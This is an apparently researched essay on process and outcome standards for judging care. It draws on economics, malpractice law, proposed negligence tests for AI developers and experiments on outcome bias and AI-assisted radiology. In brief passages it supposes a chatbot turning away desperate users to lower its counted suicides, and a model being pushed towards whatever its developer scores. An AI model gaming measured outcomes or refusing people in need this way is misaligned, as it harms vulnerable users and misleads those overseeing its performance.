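Liability and pay both reward the parts of care that other people can observe. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied what economists call the multitask problem, in which an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure some of them better than others. One of their examples is paying teachers based on pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of what is tested.

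In the main version of their model, effort is equally burdensome to the worker whichever task it goes to, so a bonus for one task draws effort away from the others. The harder the other tasks are to measure, the weaker the bonus should be. Sometimes the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the employer can measure one task well and workers respond strongly to bonuses.

A process standard can distort care by shifting time from unrecorded work to recorded work. Suppose a doctor has 15 minutes with each patient and a list of six recorded checks that take two minutes each. Left to herself, she does the three that matter for this patient and spends nine minutes listening. If the clinic pays for each completed check, she does all six and has three minutes left to listen. Her recorded performance doubles, but she may miss the reason the patient came. A safe harbour based on completing the checklist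 would give her a similar incentive, even without the payment.

An outcome standard has the same weakness if it covers only some outcomes. If a regulator judges a clinic by deaths within 30 days, the clinic has less reason to treat pain or disability, and some reason to avoid patients who are likely to die. The developer of a mental health chatbot could reduce the number of suicides counted among its users by making the chatbot turn away anyone who sounded desperate, even if those people then fared worse.

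Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest separating the tasks, with strong incentives for the worker whose results are easy to measure and weak ones for the worker whose results are not. In a clinic, software could check doses and allergies while a salaried clinician talks with the patient. But a frightened patient may mention an allergy only after someone has listened for a while, so the tasks do not always separate cleanly. *Multitasking and mixed systems for provider payment* instead supports combining payment methods in health care, for instance by paying providers partly through a fixed sum per patient. This helps to balance effort across services when performance measures are imperfect.

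The prediction also depends on tasks competing for attention. If they don't compete, rewarding one task could improve another. For example, a doctor who takes a fuller history to complete a checklist may also notice problems that are not on it. A language model does not run out of time as a doctor does, but its tasks can still compete because its developer has a limited number of engineers and users will read only so much of a reply. Training can also push a model towards whatever the developer scores, at the expense of what the developer doesn't score.

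### Why outcomes are noisy

Even a complete record of outcomes may say little about the quality of care unless it covers a great many patients. Suppose a group of clinics wants to know whether an AI tool reduces serious harm from 2.0 to 1.8 per cent of patients. It randomly assigns half its patients to care with the tool. Researchers usually want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size, which they call 80 per cent power. They also usually set significance at 5 per cent, meaning that if the tool made no difference, they would wrongly find one only 5 per cent of the time. For two rates p₁ and p₂, the number of people they need in each group is roughly:

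n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from choosing 80 per cent power and 5 per cent significance. Detecting a fall in the harm rate from 2.0 to 1.8 per cent takes about 73,000 people per group. If the tool also cuts clinicians' errors by a tenth, from 30 to 27 per cent, detecting that change requires only about 3,500 per group.

The difference arises mainly because harm is rarer than error. Among 73,000 patients, a 2 per cent harm rate produces 1,460 harmed patients, and among 3,500 patients, a 30 per cent error rate produces 1,050 errors. The numbers of events are similar, but the harm study needs about twenty times as many patients. A study that assigns whole clinics to one kind of care would need more patients than these figures suggest, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar results (clustering).

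Mant and Hicks (1995), in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, compared process and outcome measures for heart attack care. They imagined two otherwise identical English hospitals, each admitting 450 heart attack patients a year. Hospital A used none of four proven treatments, which included aspirin and clot-dissolving drugs, and 30 per cent of its patients died. Full use of all four would have cut that to about 14 per cent. They then calculated how long it would take to show that Hospital B was better, using either its death rate or its use of the treatments.

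| Deaths at Hospital B | Time needed using deaths | Data needed using treatments |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 1 year | 12 patients per hospital |
| 25% | 3 years | 27 patients per hospital |
| 29% | 73 years | 4 months |

The example favours the process measure because Hospital A gives nobody the treatments, but that measure is still far more sensitive if one hospital gives them to 50 per cent of patients and the other to 60 per cent. If the death rate falls steadily from 30 per cent when nobody is treated to 14 per cent when everyone is, the two hospitals' death rates are 22 and 20.4 per cent. By the formula above, detecting the difference in treatment would take about 390 patients per hospital, or ten months of admissions, while detecting the difference in deaths would take about 10,200, or 23 years.

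Mant and Hicks's process measure is informative only because earlier trials had shown that the treatments save lives. This is Donabedian's point that process measures are valid only if the process is known to improve outcomes. Mant and Hicks acknowledge that their measure misses other things that affect survival, such as the skill of the team that responds to cardiac arrests. If those matter a great deal, death rates become more useful.

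### An incident-rate standard for AI

An AI system can handle enough cases to make its outcome rate meaningful, and *Reasonable AI* (Diamantis, 2025) bases a negligence test on this. An AI system would count as negligent if it caused injury at a higher rate than the combined rate for people and AI systems doing the same thing. Diamantis argues that comparing AI only with other AI is often impossible because many fields have too few systems, and that a purely human benchmark is too low because AI can and should outperform people at many tasks. In contrast, *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) treats reasonable human behaviour as the least that people should expect of a model.

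Suppose that humans handle 900,000 cases and harm 0.5 per cent of patients, while AI handles 100,000 and harms 0.3 per cent. That is 4,800 patients harmed in a million cases, so a bar set at the average harm rate is 0.48 per cent. If AI later handles 900,000 cases and humans 100,000, with the same harm rates, the total falls to 3,200 and the bar to 0.32 per cent. A newcomer that harms 0.4 per cent of patients, and is too small to move the average, would pass at first and fail later even though its harm rate had not changed.

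The same systems would fare differently under other benchmarks. Choi (2024), in *AI Malpractice*, cites a suggestion by the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld that an autonomous vehicle might escape liability if it is at least twice as safe as human drivers. The table applies this benchmark to care, along with the others.

| Benchmark | Maximum harm rate | AI at 0.4% | AI at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 0.50% | Pass | Pass |
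| Combined, AI handles a tenth of cases | 0.48% | Pass | Pass |
| Combined, AI handles nine-tenths of cases | 0.32% | Fail | Pass |
| Twice as safe as humans | 0.25% | Fail | Fail |

Diamantis argues that the combined standard would encourage companies to release all the systems that make people safer overall, and only those. This holds if a new system replaces average care, but can fail otherwise. Once the bar is 0.32 per cent, the developer of the newcomer at 0.4 per cent would be liable even in a town where the system could prevent harm because its users would otherwise see human doctors. Before AI spreads, a system at 0.45 per cent would pass even if all its users would otherwise have used a safer AI at 0.3 per cent.

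The standard also compensates either all of the people a company injures or none of them. In Corporate Crime Reporter's interview *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, Diamantis confirmed that a company would owe nothing for a death caused by a malfunctioning self-driving car if its cars had fewer accidents than the baseline. If they had more, the company would be liable for the accidents they caused. If the baseline were an injury rate of 0.48 per cent, a developer that handled a million cases would pay for none of the injuries if there were 4,700, but for all of them if there were 4,900.

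Harm rates are harder to compare in care than in driving because patients differ so much in how ill they are. The rates of 0.5 per cent for humans and 0.3 per cent for AI could come from the following mix of cases.

| | Share of cases that are mild | Harm in mild cases | Harm in serious cases | Overall harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 80% | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| AI | 95% | 0.2% | 2.2% | 0.3% |

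The AI does worse than doctors in both kinds of case and still passes easily, because it sees so few serious ones. An AI that mainly served very sick people could fail despite being better than doctors at every level of severity. A court could set a separate standard for each level, but it would need reliable data on severity, and companies would argue over which cases count as the same type of conduct.

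An average can also hide harm to one group. Suppose 5,000 of the AI's 100,000 users describe their symptoms in a dialect it handles badly, and 3 per cent of them, or 150 people, come to harm. If another 150 come to harm among the other 95,000 users, the overall rate is still 0.3 per cent. The AI would pass, although people in the smaller group face six times the average human harm rate, and none of them would receive compensation. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, similarly warned that when professionals rely on AI tools, injuries may become less common overall but be spread unevenly, and injured people may regularly lose in court because the errors are statistical certainties rather than anyone's fault.

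Diamantis told Corporate Crime Reporter that states already collect much of the data the standard needs. That is plausible for car crashes but much less so for chatbot conversations. If an AI harms 0.6 per cent of its users and half of those cases go unrecorded, its measured rate is 0.3 per cent and it passes. A developer that followed up with its users would find the missing cases and fail, so the standard could reward developers for not following up.

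Chance is a particular problem for small developers. A system with a true harm rate of 0.4 per cent would need to handle about 56,000 cases to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that it was below a bar of 0.48 per cent. Over a newcomer's 2,000 cases, that system would cause an average of 8 injuries, compared with 9.6 for a system exactly at the bar, and chance could easily put either one on the wrong side of the bar.

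### A malpractice standard for AI developers

In the *DePaul Law Review*, Choi proposes judging the people who build AI by how they work, including how they select training data, choose settings and test the result. Choi argues that courts should defer to an occupation's customs when three conditions hold: its work depends on judgement because the science is uncertain, that uncertainty makes some bad results unavoidable, and society needs the service despite them.

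In 2024 Choi thought the case for AI developers was close on the first two conditions but that AI was not yet essential, and so recommended strict liability for the time being. The American Law Institute's first Restatement of Torts took a similar approach to aviation in 1938, classing flying as ultrahazardous because pilots could not fully control aircraft, crashes did serious harm, and flying was not yet a common or essential way to travel. AI health advice is now common, but common use alone does not make a service essential.

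As AI becomes part of ordinary life, Choi would have courts move away from strict liability. If experts agreed on a baseline, such as testing a model on cases outside its training data, courts would apply ordinary reasonable care. If experts disagreed, perhaps about how many simulated conversations with suicidal users a chatbot should handle before release, courts would accept any practice with competent professional support, much as they do for doctors under the *Bolam* test. Users would also gain some protection from one-sided terms of service, since professionals cannot disclaim malpractice liability by contract.

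This depends on courts being able to see how developers work. Choi is fairly hopeful about that, because measured error rates provide more objective evidence of care than the tests available for conventional software. But Choi's standard for disputed questions relies on custom. Peters finds that many courts are abandoning custom as the standard for doctors, and AI developers' customs are much newer than doctors' customs.

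Under Diamantis's standard, the 5,000 users whose dialect the AI handles badly would get nothing as long as the overall rate stayed low. Under Choi's malpractice standard, they could win by proving that competent developers test for such differences and this one did not. The users would probably lose if experts disagreed about whether the test was needed and many respectable developers skipped it.

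## Experiments on how people judge care

To find out what influences people when they judge care, psychologists give them short written cases, or vignettes, that differ in only one detail. Some experiments vary what happened to the patient, while others keep the patient's injury the same and vary what the doctor did.

### The same conduct with a different result

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a 55-year-old man whose chest pain has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His doctor decides to go ahead. Twenty students rated the quality of the thinking behind that decision, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

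This is outcome bias, judging the same decision more harshly because it turned out badly. Baron and Hershey gave the students all the relevant probabilities, so the students did not need to infer from the result what the doctor had known. This also helped separate outcome bias from hindsight bias, in which people who know the result overestimate how predictable it was.

In another of their experiments, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them, with a red card paying each of them $20. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the classmate tried the unknown deck and lost, sensibly switched to the half-red deck, and lost again. In another, the classmate won with the unknown deck, switched even though the win was a reason to stay, and won again. Although the losing classmate had made the better second choice, 12 students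 became less willing to let that classmate choose for them and 3 became more willing. For the winning classmate, 1 student became less willing and 13 became more willing.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. Participants rated the doctor's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a gap of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient had made the decision himself, the gap was 0.77 standard deviations. Both gaps are bigger than those in the original experiment, where students saw every version and many repeated their earlier ratings.

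The two groups differed more on whether the result should count. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students, and seven said it should not. In the replication, only 44 of 705 people said it definitely or probably should not. Most of the public may therefore favour something like an outcome standard, although some people may have thought the question was about the possible outcomes a careful doctor weighs in advance. Even the 44 who said the result should not count gave higher ratings after a success.

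People who read about a success were also slightly more likely to think that most others would have chosen the operation (an average of 4.04 out of 5, compared with 3.78 after a failure). A legal test based on custom compares a doctor's conduct with what other doctors do, which is supposed to keep hindsight out. If knowing the result changes people's beliefs about what others do, the test can't keep hindsight out completely.

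Medical training does not remove outcome bias. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) asked 112 anaesthetists to review 21 cases in which a patient had come to harm. Each case had a second version that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The reviewers judged the care by their own sense of reasonable and prudent practice. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one cut the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28.

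None of these experiments included people who didn't know the result, so they can't show whether a bad result lowers ratings or a good one raises them. *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias* (Plaum, Visser and colleagues, 2024) included such a group. In that study, 191 Dutch doctors, mostly emergency physicians, judged four emergency cases chosen to range from excellent care to poor. The table shows the share of doctors who called the care adequate in three of the cases.

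| Case and intended quality of care | Good result | Result not given | Bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good care | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Trauma, below-average care | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain, poor care | 24% | 8% | 5% |

Nearly all of the effect on ratings of good care came from doctors marking it down after a bad result, while most of the effect on ratings of poor care came from doctors excusing carelessness that had done no harm. In the fourth case, a headache with excellent care, the result made no significant difference. That fits the intuition that a careful driver who kills a dog deserves no extra blame. But in the abdominal pain case, where the care was good rather than excellent, a bad result still cut support for it by about half.

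Outcome bias of this size could change who can bring a claim, because a patient usually needs an expert to say the care fell short. Suppose a lawyer shows the abdominal pain case to three doctors who judge it independently. If they know about the bad result, the chance that at least one calls the care inadequate is 91 per cent (1 − 0.44³). If they don't, it is 41 per cent (1 − 0.84³). The defence can look for experts too, and if it asks three doctors who know the result, the chance that at least one calls the care adequate is 82 per cent (1 − 0.56³). The *Bolam* test therefore gives doctors some protection against outcome bias.

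van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical* Reasoning?, found the same bias among people who train doctors. At the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners marked six trainees' decisions out of 10, with 6 as the pass mark. One trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. In one version the patient recovers, and in the other the patient gets worse because there was a clot. Across the six cases, the average mark was 6.26 after a good result and 5.25 after a bad one.

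The lower mark may be the fairer one, because every trainee had overlooked a plausible second diagnosis and the good results may have hidden a real mistake. The experiment had no group that gave marks without knowing the result, so it can't show which mark is fairer.

The supervisors' written feedback gave little sign that the result had influenced them. About 97 per cent of their points concerned the process, such as the steps the trainee took to reach a diagnosis. But after a bad result, they made an average of 2.35 negative points instead of 1.80. Marking the trainees again after writing the feedback made no significant difference. A reviewer who explains a verdict entirely in terms of process may still have reached it because of the outcome.

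The effect was smaller in a study of how people respond to hospital investigations. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, recruited 212 people through Twitter/X, including 71 healthcare staff and 41 experts in patient safety. Each read about three incidents and what an investigation had found. On average, participants rated the staff's responsibility at 2.99 out of 5 when the patient suffered little or no harm and 3.25 when the patient died. They also chose 67 punitive recommendations after a death, compared with 42 after little or no harm. Six of the 41 experts chose at least one when there was little or no harm, and ten did after a death, but those numbers are too small to show whether expertise reduces the bias.

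The simplest remedy is to hide the result from the reviewer. This is easier with a chatbot than with a doctor, whose notes may also record the patient's decline. The transcript of Ben's conversation ends before he dies, so reviewers could judge it alongside Ana's without knowing which of them survived. This remedy would not help a jury in a lawsuit over Ben's death, because the jurors would know that he died.

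### The same injury with different conduct

Michael Bernstein, a psychologist at Brown University, and his colleagues asked 1,334 adults to act as jurors in a lawsuit against a radiologist. The radiologist had missed a brain bleed or a cancer, and the patient had suffered serious harm. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found and whether the jurors learned its error rate. *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share of jurors who sided with the patient in each version.

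| What the jurors learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Jurors were harsher on a radiologist who had overruled a correct AI, but they did not judge the radiologist significantly differently when the AI had made the same mistake. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein explains that people tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". Jurors who were told the AI's error rates were more sympathetic to the radiologist. In the cancer case, though, this information shifted the results by only six or seven points, which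 could be chance with roughly 136 people in each group.

A process judgement should take account of the AI's error rates because the radiologist could have known them. If only 1 per cent of the scans that the AI clears are abnormal, an all-clear is good evidence that nothing is wrong. The false alarm rate is a weaker excuse for missing a bleed. If half of the AI's flags are correct, a flagged patient has an even chance of a bleed, and this patient was about to receive a clot-dissolving drug that makes bleeding worse. A careful radiologist would look again, but many jurors seem to have forgiven the mistake because of the false alarm rate.

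*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* (2026), the team's next experiment, tested whether jurors would side with the patient less often if the radiologist had read the scan twice. All 282 participants read that the AI had flagged the brain bleed and that the radiologist had seen the flag and still found no bleed. In one version the radiologist read the scan once, with the flag in view, and in the other the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. After one reading, 74.7 per cent of jurors sided with the patient (106 of 142), compared with 52.9 per cent after two (74 of 140).

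AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that the researchers told jurors that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use, which is a process standard. Jurors can reasonably give credit for an independent first reading, because it could stop the AI's answer from influencing the radiologist's. But these jurors couldn't tell a careful first reading from a ten-second glance. If hospitals learn that two recorded readings win cases, they may make sure that radiologists record both readings but not that they read carefully, as the multitask problem predicts. The experiment also didn't test whether a second reading protects a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

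Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, worries that radiologists will stop disagreeing with AI because the legal risk of being wrong is too great. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, he says that patients would then face needless tests and anxiety. Wei and colleagues' model of a doctor protecting herself predicts something similar, and the brain bleed results suggest roughly how strong this pressure might be. Suppose a doctor has a 50 per cent chance of losing a lawsuit if she and the AI are both wrong, and a 73 per cent chance if she wrongly overrules it. If both mistakes are equally costly, she is legally safer following the AI whenever she thinks it has at least a 41 per cent chance of being right. The pressure to accept an AI's flag is probably even stronger, because patients rarely sue over a false alarm.

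When doctors use AI to choose a treatment, it may recommend something that departs from standard care. Some legal scholars feared that malpractice law would punish doctors for taking such advice. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this concern with 2,000 American adults, and *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in the United States and Germany. In the scenario, a patient named Ella has ovarian cancer. An AI system recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one, her doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table shows the average ratings from 1,202 American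 adults, arranged by the dose Ella received.

| Dose that Ella received | The AI recommended it | The AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

Doctors were rated 0.42 points higher when they gave the dose the AI recommended, whichever dose it was, and 0.29 points higher when they gave the standard dose, whatever the AI recommended. The American public therefore seems to give an AI recommendation at least as much weight as standard care. When the AI recommends a non-standard dose, the doctor has one of these two advantages whether she accepts or rejects it, and the ratings for those choices were close (5.16 and 5.03). Tacconelli and colleagues call them statistically equivalent. Their test would have counted ratings as equivalent even with a gap of about 0.8 points, which is larger than any difference in the table, but their estimates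 suggest that the real gap is probably under 0.4.

The German samples matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The 248 German doctors were more lenient than the American public and rated accepting non-standard advice about as highly as accepting standard advice. They rated a doctor who accepted standard advice at 6.03 and one who rejected it at 5.31. The 1,358 members of the German public gave less weight to the AI's recommendation and more to standard care.

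Tacconelli and colleagues published these results in September 2026 but collected the data in 2023 and 2024. Far more American doctors now use AI than did in 2023, and jurors who expect a doctor to consult it may judge her differently. The study also used only one case, about a cancer drug.

Real trials differ from all of these experiments in ways that could strengthen or weaken the effects. Mock jurors read a short case and answer alone, with no consequences for anyone, while real jurors hear experts under cross-examination, argue with each other and know that a doctor's reputation and a patient's compensation are at stake. Discussion might correct a bias if one juror points out that the doctor couldn't have known, but it might also magnify small differences. Of juries of twelve drawn at random from the people in the double-reading experiment, 94 per cent would start with a majority for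 the patient after one reading, compared with 47 per cent after two. If the starting majority usually won, a 22-point gap between individuals would become a gap of about 47 points between verdicts.

The defendant in these experiments is also always a human doctor, even when the AI made the same mistake, so the results can't show how jurors would judge the assistant that advised Ben, or its developer. People who expect AI to be perfect might be harsher on it than on a doctor, or they might see it as a tool and blame whoever relied on it. None of the experiments varied both the AI's role and the patient's outcome, so they can't show whether outcome bias is stronger or weaker when AI is involved. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision vignette* (2026) has the same gap, since every version of its case ended badly.

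### Answering for the method or for the result

Expecting to be judged may change a clinician's decisions. Psychologists study this by telling people, before they start a task, that they will have to justify either how they decided or how well things turned out. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, describe pure process accountability as answering for one's efforts, with minimal regard for the quality of the results.

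Most of the early evidence favoured process accountability. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) report that process accountability improves judgement in a wide range of tasks, while outcome accountability has mostly negative side effects, citing a 1999 review by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock among other evidence. Hoffmann et al. suggest that people pay more attention to a problem if they expect to explain how they solved it.

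Holding people accountable for outcomes can also make them reluctant to change course. In a 1992 study of sunk costs (money or effort already spent that can't be recovered), Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw found that people who had to answer for results were more likely to persist with a failing investment than people who had to answer for their method. A doctor might similarly keep a patient on a drug that hasn't worked after six weeks. Stopping it would confirm that her choice had failed, while continuing leaves some hope that the result will vindicate her. She would find it easier to stop if she only had to show that she had weighed the evidence each week.

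Someone who answers only for results may also take risks at another person's expense. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* describes an experiment by Marko Pitesa and Stefan Thau in which people made simulated investments on behalf of others. People held accountable for outcomes made more choices that were likely to profit themselves and lose the other person's money, while those held accountable for their decision process made fewer.

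People held accountable for their process also seem to react more to near misses. In an investment experiment by Tetlock and a co-author, participants accountable for their process were less satisfied with decisions that had nearly lost money, and put less into investments that had nearly failed, than those accountable only for results. This stronger reaction could be useful in a hospital, where a nurse may catch a wrong dose before it reaches the patient. An outcome standard gives nobody a reason to look into that error. But some near misses are just luck, and a doctor who changes a sound practice after each one makes a mistake similar to outcome bias.

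In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers (2011) describe a mixed record for accountability in general. Having to justify themselves can make people take contrary evidence more seriously, but it can also leave them open to being swayed by irrelevant information and by arguments that sound better than they are. Patil and his co-authors add that experiments favouring process accountability have tended to ignore what the people under review infer from the choice of standard. Doctors who must document every step, for example, may conclude that their managers don't trust them.

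Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, argue that safe nursing depends especially on accountability for outcomes, and describe the research comparing outcome and process accountability as scant and inconclusive. A nurse who is accountable for whether a patient develops a pressure ulcer has a reason to do whatever that patient needs, including things that are not on the checklist.

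The better standard may depend on the kind of judgement involved. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made judgements from several clues. Process accountability led to better judgements than outcome accountability when the task was fairly simple and people could weigh each clue separately. It had no such advantage in more complex tasks, where the meaning of one clue depended on the others. This suggests that having to explain one's method helps analytical reasoning but does little for recognising patterns.

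Care roles include tasks in which each clue can be weighed separately and tasks in which the meaning of one clue depends on the others. A nurse can decide how urgently a patient needs a doctor by adding up points for age, blood pressure and breathing rate. A therapist whose depressed patient suddenly seems calm has to decide whether he is recovering or has decided to die, and the calm can mean either, depending on what else she knows about him.

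## Records of human care under each standard

Experiments show how people judge care when a researcher controls what they know. Courts, insurers and governments have also applied process and outcome standards to real clinicians for decades, and their records show some of what followed. These records are harder to interpret because nobody assigned the patients, doctors or laws at random.

### Which patients get paid

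Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006), in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, had doctors review 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. The doctors spent an average of 1.6 hours on each file and rated from 1 to 6 their confidence that a medical error had caused the patient's injury. A rating of 4 or more counted as an error.

By that measure, 63 per cent of the claims involved an error. Patients received money in 73 per cent of those claims, compared with 28 per cent of claims with an injury but no error. The likelihood of payment rose at every step of the scale.

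| Evidence that an error caused the injury | Share of claims paid |
|---|---|
| 1 (little or none) | 19% |
| 2 (slight to modest) | 32% |
| 3 (close call, probably not) | 52% |
| 4 (close call, probably) | 61% |
| 5 (moderate to strong) | 72% |
| 6 (virtually certain) | 84% |

Deaths were about as common in claims with an error (27 per cent) as in those without one (26 per cent), so worse injuries do not explain the difference. The system's mistakes favoured doctors more often than patients. Patients got nothing despite an error in 16 per cent of all claims and got money without one in 10 per cent.

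Few claims reached a verdict. Patients won 43 per cent of the verdicts in which reviewers found an error (39 of 91) and 9 per cent of those in which they found none (11 of 117). That fits Peters's belief that juries favour doctors when in doubt, although many of the strongest claims had probably settled before trial.

The reviewers could see from the files whether the insurer had paid. If seeing a payment made them more inclined to find an error, payments would look more accurate than they were. The reviewers also often disagreed about missed or delayed diagnoses. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.80 for surgery but only 0.42 for diagnosis. Diagnosis is also the hardest part of judging advice about symptoms.

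Ten years earlier, Brennan, Sox and Burstin had reached a much bleaker conclusion in *Relation between Negligent Adverse Events and the Outcomes of Medical-Malpractice Litigation* (1996). They followed 51 claims from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, a large review of New York hospital records from 1984. By the end of 1995, 46 had closed.

| What the hospital record showed | Closed claims | Claims paid | Average payment |
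|---|---|---|---|
| No injury from treatment | 24 | 10 | $28,760 |
| Injury without negligence | 13 | 6 | $98,192 |
| Injury from negligence | 9 | 5 | $66,944 |

Permanent disability significantly predicted payment, but negligence did not. Seven of the eight patients with a permanent disability were paid. If that pattern held generally, malpractice law would be a process standard in its wording but close to an outcome standard in practice.

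The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. In Brennan's sample, patients received money in 56 per cent of the claims with negligence and 43 per cent of the others, a gap of 12 points. The sample is so small that a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for that gap runs from −24 to 48 points. Studdert and colleagues found a gap of 45 points between claims with and without an error, which is just inside that interval.

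Baker (2005), in *Reconsidering the Harvard Medical Practice Study Conclusions*, argues that the Harvard study was never designed to judge whether claims were valid. Its reviewers worked from hospital records, which may not reveal a diagnosis that a doctor missed before admission. The Harvard team acknowledged that resolving 17 doubtful cases the other way would raise the share of claims involving negligence from 17 to about 50 per cent. Some of the payments were also very small. In eight cases the hospital only wrote off the patient's bill, and reviewers had found no negligence in seven of them.

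Studdert and colleagues' much larger sample is therefore the better guide to whether payment follows error. Severity may also matter, especially in close cases. In one of Brennan's cases, the insurer thought the care had been acceptable but expected a jury to compensate the patient for a very serious neurological injury.

Neither study covers the many patients who never file a claim. In *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* (1991), Localio, Lawthers and Brennan used the same New York records and found that only 8 of 280 patients injured by negligence had filed a claim. Mello and Hemenway's *Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem* compares claims to a screening test for a rare disease. Most claims are false positives because negligent injury is rare, yet a patient with a negligent injury is more than 20 times as likely to file a claim as one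 without.

Because claims are so rare, doctors have little financial reason to take care. Suppose a careless injury does $500,000 of harm. If 8 in 280 patients claim and 73 per cent of those recover the full amount, the average payment per careless injury is about $10,400, or 2 per cent of the harm. An insurer usually pays even that. In Studdert and colleagues' sample, claims ended an average of five years after the injury, and lawyers, experts and other overheads cost 54 cents for every dollar patients received.

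### Defensive medicine

Doctors may still fear lawsuits much more than these sums would justify, since being sued takes up their time, worries them and harms their reputation. In *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) call defensive medicine positive when doctors provide unnecessary care, such as scanning every patient with a headache. They call it negative when doctors avoid risky procedures or patients, such as by refusing to deliver babies in complicated pregnancies.

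Researchers can't easily tell a defensive scan from a cautious one, so they look at what happens when the threat of a lawsuit weakens. If doctors provide less care and patients do no worse, at least some of the care they cut was probably defensive. Many American states have capped damages for pain and suffering. Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than a hundred pieces of evidence on these caps and other limits on lawsuits. They conclude that the caps generally reduce doctors' malpractice risk and the use of treatments such as heart procedures, without clear harm to patients.

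The evidence is weaker for tests and childbirth, the usual examples of defensive medicine. Some studies found that limits on lawsuits reduced testing, while others found an increase or no change. For procedures such as caesarean sections, Courtemanche and Garuccio count ten findings of a reduction, ten of an increase and thirty of no clear effect.

Frakes and Gruber studied a more extreme case, in which American military doctors could not be sued for malpractice when they treated active-duty patients on a base. Immunity led to fewer diagnostic procedures and lower spending on hospital care. It also led to more caesareans, which suggests that fear of lawsuits does not always push doctors towards more intervention. Immunity had no detectable effect on how mothers and babies fared.

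Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies and found little sign that patients do better where the threat of lawsuits is greater, as they should if that threat made care safer. Outside obstetrics, 15 of the 20 studies of deaths found no link with liability risk, and the other five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found a link.

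A *JAMA* editorial, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), objects that the review combined subtle changes in the law with other measures of risk, such as insurance premiums, which may have biased it towards finding no effect. Doctors often do not know how their state's law has changed, so a study of a legal change may not test their response to it. Courtemanche and Garuccio also caution that a null result can mean the estimate was too imprecise to detect an effect. The evidence that more liability has produced no large, general improvement is stronger than the evidence that liability never prevents an injury.

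### Changing the benchmark

Most of those studies varied how likely doctors were to be sued or how much they might have to pay. Michael Frakes, a lawyer and economist, instead studied changes in what the law required of doctors. American courts once compared a doctor with others in the same community, but many states later adopted a national standard. If doctors respond to the legal benchmark, treatment in those states should have moved closer to the national average.

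Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, estimated that adopting a national standard closed 30 to 50 per cent of the gap between state and national rates of various treatments and tests. If doctors used a procedure on 30 per cent of patients in one state and 22 per cent nationally, the 8-point gap would shrink to between 4 and 5.6 points. Frakes and colleagues (2015), in *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?*, found similar convergence in county surgery rates, especially in rural counties.

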